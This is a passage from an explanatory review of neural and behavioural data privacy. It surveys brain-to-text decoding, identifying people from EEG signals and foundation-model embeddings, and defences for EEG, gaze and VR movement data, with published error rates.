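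The character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The Next Web (2026) gives 29% and 65%. The EEG output rarely made sense, even though Lévy and colleagues used a 64-channel laboratory system and gave the program the exact time of each keypress.

Brain2Qwerty mostly reads finger movements. When it was wrong, it tended to choose a key close to the right one. It could sometimes recover a sentence that the volunteer had mistyped, but much of that ability came from its language model, which works like a spelling corrector. These results don't show that a scanner can read a sentence someone is only thinking of.

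Meta's second version, released in June 2026, no longer needs the timing of the key presses. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) reports a 39% word error rate for nine people who typed 22,000 sentences over ten hours each. The best participant's error rate was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

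More data accounts for much of the improvement. *Text Without Typing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the character error rate of the component that reads the brain signal fell from about 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Training on all nine people instead of one at a time also cut the median word error rate by almost 19 percentage points. Recordings from some users can therefore make other users' brain signals easier to decode, which matters when a company collects recordings on a large scale.

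Some apparent progress in decoding words did not come from brain activity. D'Ascoli and colleagues had reported a large gain from decoding all the words in a heard sentence together. Their program received three seconds of recording from the start of each word, so the recordings for neighbouring words overlapped. The program could use the overlap to calculate the time between the starts of words, which gives clues to the words themselves because some, such as "the", take less time to say than most.

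In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the brain recordings used by an earlier brain-to-text method with artificial signals that contained no brain activity. Accuracy on 50 common words fell only from 22.3% to 22.0%. When each real recording was decoded separately, which removes the timing clue, accuracy was 9.5%. At least a dozen later studies and benchmarks had built on or evaluated the earlier method. Brain2Qwerty seems largely unaffected by the timing problem.

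Without the shortcut, Jayalath and Parker Jones got better results by combining several recordings of the same word and adding a language model. The word error rate was 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% with five. The language model alone had an error rate of 73.8%, so the brain data helped. But the program chose from 92 words, was given each word's start time, and was trained on recordings of a person who spent about 80 hours listening in a MEG scanner. The test sentences were also short patient requests that the researchers assembled from separately recorded words, so nobody had heard them as sentences.

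Decoding is less accurate when the task is less restricted. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, describes an attempt to reconstruct sentences people had heard, using ten hours of MEG recordings per person, which got 65.8% of characters wrong. High accuracy with EEG often depends on having a short list of possible answers. For example, *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) notes that one successful system only had to choose among 20 common Turkish sentences.

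### Implants and inner speech

Implants record from inside the skull. Surgeons place tiny electrodes in the brain's motor areas, and software decodes the movements a paralysed person tries to make. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes one system that reached a word error rate of 10.22% on a shared test set, compared with 24.69% for an earlier system of the same kind. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant that lets people type by attempting to move their fingers, with as few as 30 sentences of calibration.

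These systems decode attempts to act, which people can choose not to make. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested whether implants could also detect inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, in four people with severe paralysis and electrodes in the motor cortex. Inner speech produced brain activity similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker. A program trained on sentences that participants imagined on cue decoded new imagined sentences with word error rates of 14% to 33% from a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% from a 125,000-word vocabulary.

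Those participants were cooperating, but the program also detected some words that nobody had asked them to say. When they counted coloured shapes on a screen, it picked up traces of the numbers. This is the best evidence so far that a device could decode private speech by accident. When participants thought freely, however, the output was mostly nonsense, so this isn't open-ended mind reading.

Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to prevent accidental decoding. In the first, they trained the program to treat inner speech as silence, so that it responded only when the person tried to speak. In the second, the system stayed locked until the person thought of a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The implant still has to monitor the brain for the password, as a smart speaker listens for its wake word. The password therefore prevents unintended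 output but doesn't stop a dishonest operator who has the raw recordings.

| Work | Equipment | What people did | Data from each person | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | fMRI scanner | Listened to stories | 16 hours | 92–94% of words |
| Lévy and colleagues | 64-channel EEG | Typed from memory | About 1 hour | 67% of characters |
| Lévy and colleagues | MEG scanner | Typed from memory | About 1 hour | 32% of characters |
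| Brain2Qwerty, second version | MEG scanner | Typed sentences | 10 hours | 39% of words |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones | MEG scanner | Listened to speech | About 80 hours, one person | 36.6% of words, from a list of 92 |
| Kunz and colleagues | Brain implant | Imagined sentences on cue | Repeated cued sentences | 26–54% of words, from 125,000 |

The EEG row is the closest to a consumer product, but it still overstates what one could do. Consumer headsets have one to 14 electrodes, usually fit less well, and are worn by people who move around. MEG scanners fill a shielded room. Lighter magnetic sensors may eventually make wearable MEG possible, but ordinary surroundings contain magnetic fields far stronger than the brain's. No result here suggests that today's headbands or headphones can read a wearer's sentences, let alone their silent thoughts.

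More EEG data might narrow the gap, but recordings only help train a language decoder if they are paired with the corresponding words, and millions of hours of sleep recordings are not. A headset worn by someone typing at a computer would be a better source, because an app with access to both the EEG and the keyboard could label the recordings automatically.

### Muscle signals at the wrist

Surface electromyography (sEMG) records the voltage that muscle fibres produce each time the nerve cell controlling them fires, so it gives a fairly direct view of the brain's commands. A wristband can also pick up these voltages, which don't have to pass through the skull.

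Meta's researchers described their wristband in *Nature* in 2025. They trained its software on recordings from thousands of people, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. It recognised more than 90% of gestures and handwritten characters. In live use, people held their fingers as if gripping a pen and wrote on a surface at a median of 20.9 words a minute. Further training on a person's own handwriting improved accuracy by 16%.

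That ability to work on strangers is the biggest difference from EEG. The EEG attacks on typing and speech relied on data from the victim, and none was shown to work on a new person. Anyone with the raw signal from a wristband and a good general model could read much of what the wearer wrote by hand, without tricking them into a training session.

Wristbands can also pick up text that the wearer never meant to send through them. Viswanath Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) recorded 108 people typing on ordinary keyboards with a band on each wrist. A program that decoded the typing from the wristband signals got about half of the characters wrong for people whose data it had not seen. Training it on a person's own typing and adding a language model cut the error rate to about 7%. Meta's display glasses come with only one band, which would miss the keys pressed by the other hand. But someone who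 kept the band on while working could still reveal part of what they typed on a laptop that has no connection to the glasses.

Such bands can detect intention, as companies sometimes say, but only in a narrow sense. Muscle activity begins slightly before the finger moves, and a band can register a contraction too small to see, so people can give commands with almost no visible movement. But the signal appears only after the brain has activated the muscle. Someone who thinks of a sentence without starting to write it produces no signal for the band to decode, so wristbands pose little threat to inner speech, whether or not their recordings legally count as neural data.

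A surface electromyography (sEMG) band cannot directly detect why a muscle contracted. Pinching two fingers to select an app and pinching them to pick up a coin can produce similar signals, and the software has to infer which one was a command. To do that, it has to monitor the hand continuously, so the raw signal also includes movements that were never meant as input. These could include a tremor, which doctors already measure with sEMG, or a tired worker's weakening grip.

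## Identifying people from their brain signals

A program can recognise who is wearing an EEG device if something in the recording differs between people and stays much the same in each person. EEG contains several such features, and some have little to do with the brain. Reading words from EEG is more demanding, because the program has to find a brief pattern that means the same thing each time.

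### Why one person's EEG differs from another's

The voltage at an electrode depends on how the cortex folds beneath it and how well the skull and scalp conduct, so two people with identical brain activity would still produce different recordings. Brain rhythms also differ, so one adult's alpha waves may be strongest at 9 cycles a second and another's at 11. The signal also contains background activity that weakens as frequency rises, and how steeply it weakens varies between people. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) cites earlier research in which this background stayed stable across sessions and identified people better than the strength of the usual frequency bands did.

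EEG recordings also differ between people because of the eyes, the facial muscles and the contact between electrode and skin. *Data-Efficient EEG-Based Person Identification via Time-Interval-Based Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2026) therefore warns against treating an EEG signature as purely neural. How long the signature lasts matters more to an attacker. It is likely to last longer if it depends on the skull, which changes little over years, than if it depends on the fit of the headset, which changes whenever the wearer takes it off.

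A test within one session can't separate the two, because electrode positions, contact quality and tiredness barely change. In *Balancing noise reduction and neural signature preservation in EEG biometrics*, Usman, Sultan and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 21 people wearing a 14-electrode Emotiv consumer headset. Accuracy was 97% within a session and 33.6% across sessions, a drop they attribute to electrode placement, contact quality and changes in the wearer's state. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time, so something about the person did persist across sessions, but much less than the 97% suggests. BrainPhone's identity scores have the same weakness.

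In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) report the largest study of how EEG signatures change over time, using 6,007 sessions recorded from 345 people over five years. They tested verification, which means checking a new recording against a stored one, and reported the equal error rate, as Lohr and colleagues did for gaze. This is the error rate when a program wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Guessing would give 50%.

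In that study, the equal error rate rose from 6.7% after a day to 14.3% after a year. EEG became less reliable for recognizing people, but it was still useful. At the one-year rate, a search of 1,000 people would wrongly match about 143 of them, so EEG alone would seldom be enough to identify one person in a group that size. It could still help confirm a suspicion about a particular person.

### Linking two sessions, and trying to prevent it

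Researchers often publish several EEG sessions from each participant without names. Someone who can tell which sessions came from the same person can combine what each one reveals. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, tested how easy it is to link sessions this way and how to prevent it. They used two public datasets, one with nine people and one with 54, in which participants imagined moving parts of the body. Brain-computer interfaces use such imagined movements as commands.

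The attacks rely on covariance, which measures how two signals vary together. Covariance is positive when the voltages at two electrodes tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and close to zero when they are unrelated. A table of these values for 22 electrodes holds 253 different numbers, counting each electrode's own variance. The table reflects the wearer's anatomy and the placement of the electrodes, but it also changes when the wearer imagines moving a hand. Software uses that change to decode the imagined movement, so deleting the table to hide the wearer's identity would also remove the information needed for decoding.

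Muhaimin and Nagarajan trained five attack programs on each person's first session and tested them on the second. The best identified the person from a single trial 90.8% of the time in both datasets. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time in the dataset of nine people and 1.85% of the time in the dataset of 54.

Their defence first moves each person's average covariance table to the average for the whole group. Let M be the person's average table and P the group's. Any such table A equals L(A)L(A)ᵀ, where L(A) is a triangular table that works like a square root and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The correction is then

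W = L(P) L(M)⁻¹

Multiplying the person's signal by W changes its average covariance from M to WMWᵀ, which equals P. With one electrode, W only rescales the signal. If the person's average variance is 100 and the group's is 64, W is √64/√100, or 0.8. With many electrodes, W also mixes the channels. Muhaimin and Nagarajan applied the correction at 90% strength, which in the one-electrode example means multiplying by 0.82.

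People whose tables have the same average can still differ in how much, and in which directions, their tables vary from trial to trial, so a second step adjusts each person's spread towards the group's. Neither step is enough alone. With only the averages aligned, the best attacker still identified the person in 29.5% of trials among nine people and 59.0% among 54. With both steps and some minor refinements, these figures fell to 15.6% and 9.9%.

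Much of the defence's protection comes from scattering each person's trials more widely, so an attacker might be able to average out the scatter by pooling trials. Muhaimin and Nagarajan tested this. Without the defence, pooling 50 trials identified everyone in the smaller dataset and 90.7% of people in the larger one. With the defence, no pooling method beat guessing by more than two percentage points.

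The defence lowered the accuracy of decoding imagined movements by 7.0 points in the smaller dataset, from 71.9% to 64.9%, and by 2.1 points in the larger, from 65.1% to 63.0%. In both datasets, it removed roughly a seventh of the decoder's advantage over guessing. The larger dataset had only two movements to choose between, so guessing would score 50%, and the decoder was only 15.1 points above that without the defence.

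A more serious limitation is that all five attackers used covariance, the feature the defence was designed to alter. Muhaimin and Nagarajan also tried two other attackers. One uses the signal strength at each electrode, and the other, a neural network called EEGNet, learns its own features from the recording.

| What the attacker uses | Nine people, before and after | 54 people, before and after |
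|---|---|---|
| Covariance (best of five attackers) | 90.8% → 15.6% | 90.8% → 9.9% |
| Signal strength at each electrode | 84.3% → 72.7% | 69.0% → 33.6% |
| Features learned by EEGNet | 94.4% → 83.3% | 79.1% → 38.1% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 1.85% |

Attackers can choose their method, so the last attacker's scores better indicate the remaining risk. Muhaimin and Nagarajan acknowledge this and limit their claim to covariance. They also reproduced an earlier defence by Lubin Meng and colleagues, which has the opposite weakness: it cut EEGNet's accuracy from 68.7% to 8.5%, but the best covariance attacker still reached 90.8%. The obvious next step is to combine the two defences, but it is not yet known whether both can be applied to one recording while keeping it useful.

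The correction is different for each person, so whoever applies it has to know which recordings belong to whom. It suits a laboratory or company preparing a dataset for release, but it can't protect wearers from that organization.

### What embeddings reveal

Companies may be able to share the output of an EEG foundation model instead of the recordings themselves. These models are large, general-purpose programs trained on recordings from many people, usually by predicting hidden parts of the signal. REVE, one of the largest, was trained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people. Such a model turns a few seconds of signal into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use for tasks such as detecting sleep stages. Embeddings are compact and don't look like brain waves, so a company might assume they are anonymous.

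Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested whether people could be identified from the embeddings that three models produce from brain recordings. For each of 20 people, Tai averaged the embeddings from part of a recording, then matched each remaining embedding to the nearest average. The match was correct 95% of the time with BIOT, 76% with LaBraM and 47% with EEGPT, compared with 5% for guessing. In a separate set of sleep recordings from 13 people, matches with LaBraM were correct only 20% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

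The training and test data in the main experiment came from the same run, so the high scores may partly reflect how the headset fit each person during that run. Leaving a time gap between the training and test data lowered BIOT's accuracy from 91.6% to 81.6% in one version of the test, but the headset wasn't refitted during the gap, so the lower score may also partly reflect its fit.

Tai stresses that this kind of linkage, like any re-identification, works only if the person is already in the attacker's reference set. A company that stores embeddings under its customers' names has such a set, unlike a stranger who finds one unlabelled embedding.

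Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, distinguish between singling out a record (telling it apart from all the others) and re-identifying the person behind it. Outsiders can compare an MRI scan that includes the face with photographs on social media, but hardly anyone has a named EEG recording online, so a distinctive brain signal is harder to connect to a name.

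Tai also added random noise to the embeddings before release. At the highest noise level, identification fell to between 17% and 26%. The embeddings still revealed how strong the original signal was at different frequencies. These spectral traits can support inferences about the wearer, though they are not themselves personal facts like age or illness. In the sleep recordings, a program tested on new people distinguished sleep from waking with 90.7% accuracy before the noise was added and 79.9% after. An attacker who knew the noise level reached 81.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

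Noise disrupts identification more than trait estimation because identification has to pick one person out of many, so a small displacement can move an embedding closer to the wrong person. A trait estimate only becomes less precise. In Tai's simplified model, noise of variance σ² reduces the correlation between the true trait and the estimate to 1/√(1 + σ²/α), where α is the strength of the trait in the embedding. The correlation is still 0.71 when the noise is as strong as the trait. In the actual tests, noise weakened both kinds of leak, though it reduced trait recovery less than identification. BIOT's score for recovering spectral traits fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

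### The identity trap

Lin and colleagues found that identity can dominate an embedding enough to mislead the researchers who use it. They tested LaBraM, REVE and a third model, CBraMod, on four datasets of 17 to 65 people. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the right person 59% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They trained and tested the classifier on separate blocks of time, but those blocks could come from the same recording, so these figures probably overstate how well it would work on another day.

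The "trap" is that a model meant to detect a condition may instead recognise the people who have it. An earlier evaluation had reported up to 90.5% accuracy at detecting chronic stress from EEG, with the same people in the training and test data. When Lin and colleagues used different people for training and testing, their three models scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing. The same embeddings could therefore be nearly useless for detecting stress and still identify people well.

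Some of the identifying information comes from the background decline in signal strength described earlier. Removing that decline from the recordings lowered identification accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points with LaBraM and CBraMod, but made almost no difference with REVE.

Lin and colleagues then removed every direction in the embeddings along which people's averages differed. The simple classifier's accuracy fell to roughly chance, but a more flexible, nonlinear classifier still identified up to 56% of people from REVE's embeddings. A company that checked its anonymised data with only the simple classifier would have wrongly concluded that nobody could be recognised.

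Removing identity information also made the models 6 to 12 points better at distinguishing rest from mental arithmetic on the dataset in which people switched between the two. Identity information had been interfering with that task, so protecting privacy doesn't always make a product worse.

### Why a general model can fail at verification

In *NeuroShield*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2026) found LaBraM poor at verifying identity, which seems to conflict with these results. They compared it with NeuroShield, a foundation model they trained specifically to recognise people, using recordings of 15,762 people. Each person's first session served as the stored reference and later sessions as the test. The table gives equal error rates, all from one second of EEG except in the last row.

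| Model | Research equipment (345 people) | Emotiv headset (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM, as released | 44.32% | 47.16% |
| LaBraM, tuned | 10.27% | 31.25% |
| NeuroShield, as released | 16.79% | 21.05% |
| NeuroShield, tuned | 7.71% | 14.75% |
| NeuroShield, tuned, four seconds of EEG | 5.47% | 9.57% |

In NeuroShield's test, LaBraM as released was barely better than guessing, although it did well at a similar task in the other two studies. The timing of the recordings probably explains much of the difference. Tai matched data from a single run, and Lin and colleagues often trained on part of the same recording they tested on, whereas NeuroShield required a person's signature to still match in a new session.

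The analysis of the embeddings also differed between the studies. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to find the directions in which the people in a particular group differed. Fallahi and colleagues measured the overall similarity of two embeddings, which also depends on everything else the model records about the signal, such as how alert the wearer was. Two recordings of the same person can therefore have dissimilar embeddings, even if both embeddings contain information that identifies the person.

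The results of tuning on the larger dataset support this explanation. LaBraM's error fell to 10.27%, almost the same as the 10.25% of a conventional identification model on the same data. Fewer than 30 people in the Emotiv dataset were available for tuning, because some had to be kept for testing, and LaBraM's error stayed at 31.25%. No experiment has varied timing, method and tuning data one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

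LaBraM's poor result is therefore weak evidence that wearers are safe from identification, because an attacker could use NeuroShield, which is open source and has less than half the error on the same consumer headset. The Emotiv figures are imprecise because few users were tested. Those users' sessions were at most a few days apart, so errors after a year would probably be higher. But an attacker with hours of recording could use more than four seconds of it, which could lower the error.

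Fallahi and colleagues left out the model REVE because its licence prohibits biometric identification. Lin and colleagues identified people more reliably with REVE than with any other model they tested, with at least 97% accuracy on every dataset. The licence prevented a careful test of this risk, but it would be unlikely to deter someone who already intended to misuse the data.

Companies selling EEG headphones for daily use could also train better models than researchers can. On the larger dataset, NeuroShield improved more with data from people who had repeated sessions than with data from additional people recorded once. Someone who wears EEG headphones to work every day supplies repeated sessions.

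### Removing identity before release

Adding noise is the simplest defence, and differential privacy is the formal way to decide how much to add. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result, roughly to a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan added noise by standard methods of this kind, the recordings became nearly useless for decoding movements but still partly revealed who made them. The decoder's accuracy fell to between 29% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four movements. The best covariance attacker still identified the right person out of nine in 22% to 34% of trials.

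*E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026) describes a way to add noise to the signals recorded by headsets that users can't modify. A radio transmitter in the room, for example in a classroom where students wear EEG headsets, disturbs the signal as the electrodes pick it up. But the reported privacy guarantee for 100 people is an ε of 38.12, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 36 million billion. A guarantee that weak is practically meaningless. The noise may still hinder some attacks, but this could only be shown by testing those attacks.

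In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) try to remove identity more selectively. They assume the device keeps the raw EEG and releases only 17 summary features, such as the strength of each frequency band and the balance between left and right. Using recordings of 36 people at rest and doing mental arithmetic, they first showed that these features reveal a great deal. NeuroPriv then converts the features into a new set of numbers. During training, one part of the program learns to distinguish rest from arithmetic, while three others learn to predict the wearer's identity, gender and age group. The program adjusts the conversion to make the first task easier and the other three harder.

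| What a program predicts | Original features | After NeuroPriv | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic | 78.8% | 78.1% | 50% |
| Identity | 69.2% | 20.6% | 2.8% |
| Gender | 85.8% | 56.3% | 50% |
| Age group | 78.9% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

Gomasta and colleagues trained new attack models on the converted data, which is a fairer test than reusing models trained only on the original data. Identification accuracy fell by more than two-thirds, with almost no loss in task performance. It was still about seven times better than guessing, though, and an attacker who could combine many readings from the same person might do better.

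More importantly, the results may not hold for new wearers. In separate tests of simpler defences, Gomasta and colleagues divided the same recordings differently. With no defence applied, accuracy was then 32.2% for age group, about the same as guessing, and 60.8% for the arithmetic task. These much lower scores suggest that the higher ones in the table depended partly on recognising people who were also in the training data. If so, the features may not have revealed age even without NeuroPriv, and its 78.1% accuracy on the task may be too high to expect for someone who has just bought the headset.

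## Masking movement and gaze data

Defences similar to those for EEG exist for movement and gaze data, and researchers have tested some of them on far more people than the EEG versions. They alter the data a headset records so that an attacker learns less from it but an app or a spectator can still use it.

*Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) compares three of the simplest ways to alter movement data. Noise adds a random amount to every position, which makes movement jittery. Smoothing replaces each position with the average of the most recent ones, which makes movement softer but delayed. Downsampling holds one position for several frames and then jumps to the current one. If a hand moves through 0, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres in four frames, smoothing over three frames puts it at 20 in the last frame, while downsampling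 by three gives 0, 0, 0 and 30.

These changes do not by themselves guarantee a limit on what an attacker can learn, whereas differential privacy, the formal method behind some of the EEG defences, does.

### Differential privacy, with an example

A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs:

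Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0, the output is equally likely either way and reveals nothing about that person. If ε is 1, an output can be at most 2.7 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. If ε is 5, it can be at most 148 times as likely.

A company that holds everyone's data can add noise to the statistics it publishes, or each user's device can add noise before it sends anything, which is called local differential privacy. In the local version, D and D′ are two possible values for one person. This version needs more noise, but the user doesn't have to trust the recipient.

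The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, in which small amounts are the most likely and larger ones are exponentially rarer. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data could change the result.

Suppose a headset adds noise to its wearer's height, using an assumed range of about 1.50 to 1.83 metres. Δ is then 33 centimetres, and with ε = 1 the average size of the noise is also 33 centimetres. The headset reports 1.60 metres, and an attacker wants to know whether the wearer is 1.55 or 1.80 metres tall. The noise would be 5 centimetres for the shorter person and 20 for the taller, so the report is e^((20−5)/33), or about 1.6, times as likely to come from the shorter person. An attacker who began with even odds would now be 61% sure it was the shorter person. With ε = 5, the average size of the noise is only 6.6 centimetres, and the same report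 would make the attacker 91% sure.

Those figures are for a single report. When a method releases several values with independent noise, their ε values add up, and the total is called the privacy budget. At ε = 1 per report, a headset that drew fresh noise 90 times a second would reach a total of 90 in the first second. The attacker could also average those reports, which would reduce the typical error for a wearer standing still to about 5 centimetres after one second and 0.6 centimetres after a minute.

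### Why a gaze stream is hard to protect

When masking height, a headset can avoid this problem by generating the noise once and reusing it. That wouldn't work for gaze, because shifting every gaze direction by the same amount leaves the pattern of eye movements intact.

Adding fresh noise to every sample fails for another reason. During a 0.3-second fixation, a tracker that takes 90 samples a second records 27 almost identical gaze directions. Averaging them cuts independent noise to about a fifth, from 5 degrees to about 1, for example. Even a strict ε of 0.1 per sample adds up to 2.7 over that fixation and 540 over a minute of gaze, which is too high for the privacy guarantee to be meaningful.

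In an early attempt in 2019, Julian Steil and colleagues applied differential privacy to features, which are summary measurements computed over windows of time, and kept only some of the data to reduce the noise required. In *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations* (2020), Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues point out that such features are still highly correlated over time. Standard methods assume that values from different moments are unrelated, or that the attacker doesn't know how they are related. When that assumption fails, the real ε is higher than the stated one.

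Bozkir and colleagues' own approach converts a series of features into slow and fast components, keeps only the slowest, adds Laplace noise and converts the result back. The components are less correlated than the original values, and there are fewer of them to protect. But the noise has to grow with the length of the recording, so they also tried cutting recordings into chunks of 32, 64 or 128 values. Another version adds noise to the differences between successive values, which are much less correlated than the values. They report that these methods hid identity better than earlier ones, with essentially no loss of accuracy on tasks such as recognising what type of document someone was reading.

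The method seems to understate the privacy loss for a whole recording, because it sets the recording's budget to the largest ε of any chunk instead of the sum. That rule is sound when the chunks come from different people, but here they all come from the same person, so their budgets should be added. The method also relies on a trusted company to collect the recordings and alter them before release, so it offers no protection from an app that receives gaze data live.

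Kaleido, a system published in 2021, works in real time. According to *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021), it adapts how it allocates the privacy budget within each window of time. It protects where people look but not the timing of their eye movements. Bozkir and colleagues note in their study of attitudes to augmented reality that Kaleido's users still enjoyed the virtual experience. However, a limit on privacy loss in each window is much weaker than a limit on the whole session, because a long session contains many windows.

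Other researchers have given up the formal guarantee. Brendan David-John and colleagues downsampled gaze in space and time. In 2024 Ethan Wilson and colleagues proposed smoothing, which replaces each sample with a weighted average of the preceding 1.2 seconds. Smoothing later proved very effective on gaze alone. If the newest samples count most, the smoothed gaze trails the real gaze by roughly 0.4 seconds, which would be awkward for an app that responds to a glance.

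### MetaGuard: noise on body measurements

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song, 2022) describes MetaGuard, a counterpart to a browser's private mode for head and hand movement data. MetaGuard adds noise, using local differential privacy, to disguise height, wingspan, arm proportions and other measurements. It draws the noise once, at the start of each session, so an attacker can't average it away during play. An attacker who can link sessions by other means, such as a username, could still average across them.

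MetaGuard scales movement instead of shifting it. If a player is 1.70 metres tall and the software randomly picks a false height of 1.80, it multiplies the headset's height above the floor by 1.80/1.70. A crouch at 0.85 metres becomes 0.90, and the floor stays at zero. Adding 10 centimetres would make a player who lay down appear to float 10 centimetres above the floor, which would reveal the offset.

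Nair and colleagues reran three published identification attacks on recordings altered at three settings.

| Recordings | Candidates | No defence | Low privacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Saber | 55,541 | 94.33% | 15.59% | 6.10% | 2.19% |
| Watching 360-degree video | 511 | 95% | 81.10% | 45.29% | 26.51% |
| A game designed to collect personal data | 30 | 100% | 5.44% | 4.59% | 4.0% |

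The protection varies greatly between activities. At the low setting, the attack still identified four in five of the people watching video. Even the 2.19% identification rate for Beat Saber is about 1,200 times the rate expected from guessing among 55,541 players.

MetaGuard's formal guarantee is also weaker than the ε values for single measurements, because it protects several measurements at once and their privacy budgets add up. For height alone, ε is 5, 3 or 1, depending on the setting. The total is about 5 at the high-privacy setting and more than 30 at the low one, which allows a probability to change by a factor of more than ten trillion. At the low setting, the guarantee is about as meaningless as E-MagDiP's was for EEG.

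Less is known about the effect on play. The researchers chose the settings by playing games themselves, one as a novice and one as an expert, and ran no user study. They recommend the low setting for competitive games and suggest that Beat Saber players may want to switch off the wingspan and arm defences, which interfere with the game. A serious player would therefore probably get less protection than the table shows.

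MetaGuard runs inside the app, so it can protect players from game servers and other players, but not from the headset maker or a malicious app.

### Deep Motion Masking: a false way of moving

MetaGuard disguises a few body measurements but leaves rotation untouched, so it can't stop an attack that identifies people from rotation alone. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), a team that included two of MetaGuard's creators, exploited this gap in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*. They trained a stronger attack on over three hours of movement from each of 500 Beat Saber players. Given only one number per frame, describing the rotation of the left hand, it identified the correct player from 30 seconds of movement 84% of the time.

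Deep Motion Masking instead alters the whole movement. Two networks were first trained to compare recordings. One predicts whether two players are playing the same level, and it was right 99.4% of the time on new recordings. The other predicts whether two recordings come from the same person, and it was right 92.8% of the time. A third network, the anonymiser, was then trained to change movement so that the first network still predicts the same level but the second predicts different people.

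The anonymiser also receives 32 random numbers. Keeping them fixed during a session gives the player a consistent false style of movement, and changing them for the next session gives the player a different one. A final network removes some of the jitter. The system can run live because it uses only past and present frames and adds less than a millisecond of delay.

Nair and colleagues used their new attack to compare the two defences on 1,000 players. They tested an unaware attacker, who trained on ordinary recordings, and an adaptive attacker, who knew about the defence and trained on altered recordings.

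| Defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep Motion Masking | 3.7% | 0.1% |

Against the adaptive attacker, MetaGuard achieved almost nothing, because the program learned to ignore the altered measurements and rely on everything else.

The 0.1% for Deep Motion Masking equals guessing, but it is suspiciously low, because knowing about a defence shouldn't make an attacker worse. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happened because they trained the anonymiser against a network of the same design as the attack. Two older attack programs, which work differently, scored 1.2% and 3.5% in the adaptive test. The higher figure is 35 times the rate from guessing, though still far below 96.3%.

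The attacker in this test trained on a single masked session from each player, but a stronger adaptive attack is possible. The masking software is open source, and many players have unmasked recordings on public leaderboards. An attacker could mask those recordings hundreds of times with different random numbers and train a program to find what stays the same. Nair and colleagues didn't test this attack, and their method has no mathematical guarantee of protection against it.

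To test how natural the masked movement looks, the researchers showed 182 people sets of four Beat Saber replays and asked which one, if any, had been altered. People picked replays masked by the new method only slightly more often than unaltered ones, which they wrongly picked 18% of the time. They picked replays altered by MetaGuard nearly three times as often as those masked by the new method. A program can still tell masked movement from natural movement almost perfectly, so masking may hide who a player is without hiding that the player is using it.

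These people watched replays rather than playing with masked movement themselves. In a simulation of 1,000 games, masking moved cuts by an average of 6.5 centimetres relative to the centre of the block, but changed the score by only 0.7%. A score change that small would matter a lot to someone near the top of a leaderboard, even if it mattered little to a spectator, and Nair and colleagues advise against using the method for remote surgery or competitive e-sports. They trained and tested it only on Beat Saber, so nobody knows how well it would disguise movement during a conversation, which is less repetitive and for which far less training data exists.

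### Protecting each signal separately

Headsets record gaze and movement together, but most defences cover only one. In *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) tested an attacker who has both. They used recordings of 38 people exploring virtual scenes in two sessions. They smoothed the gaze data with Wilson's method and disguised height and wingspan with parts of MetaGuard. They then retrained the attack program on the altered data.

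| Signals the attacker used | Correct without protection | Correct with every signal protected |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 62.5% | 10.0% |
| Head position | 60.0% | 38.9% |
| Hand positions | 42.5% | 54.4% |
| All three | 75.0% | 40.8% |

Smoothing worked very well when the program had only gaze data. But when the researchers smoothed gaze and left head and hand movement unchanged, the program identified 72.5% of people, almost as many as with no protection at all. When they protected all three, it still identified 40.8%, mainly because the defence for the hands didn't work, as it hides how long someone's arms are but not how they move them.

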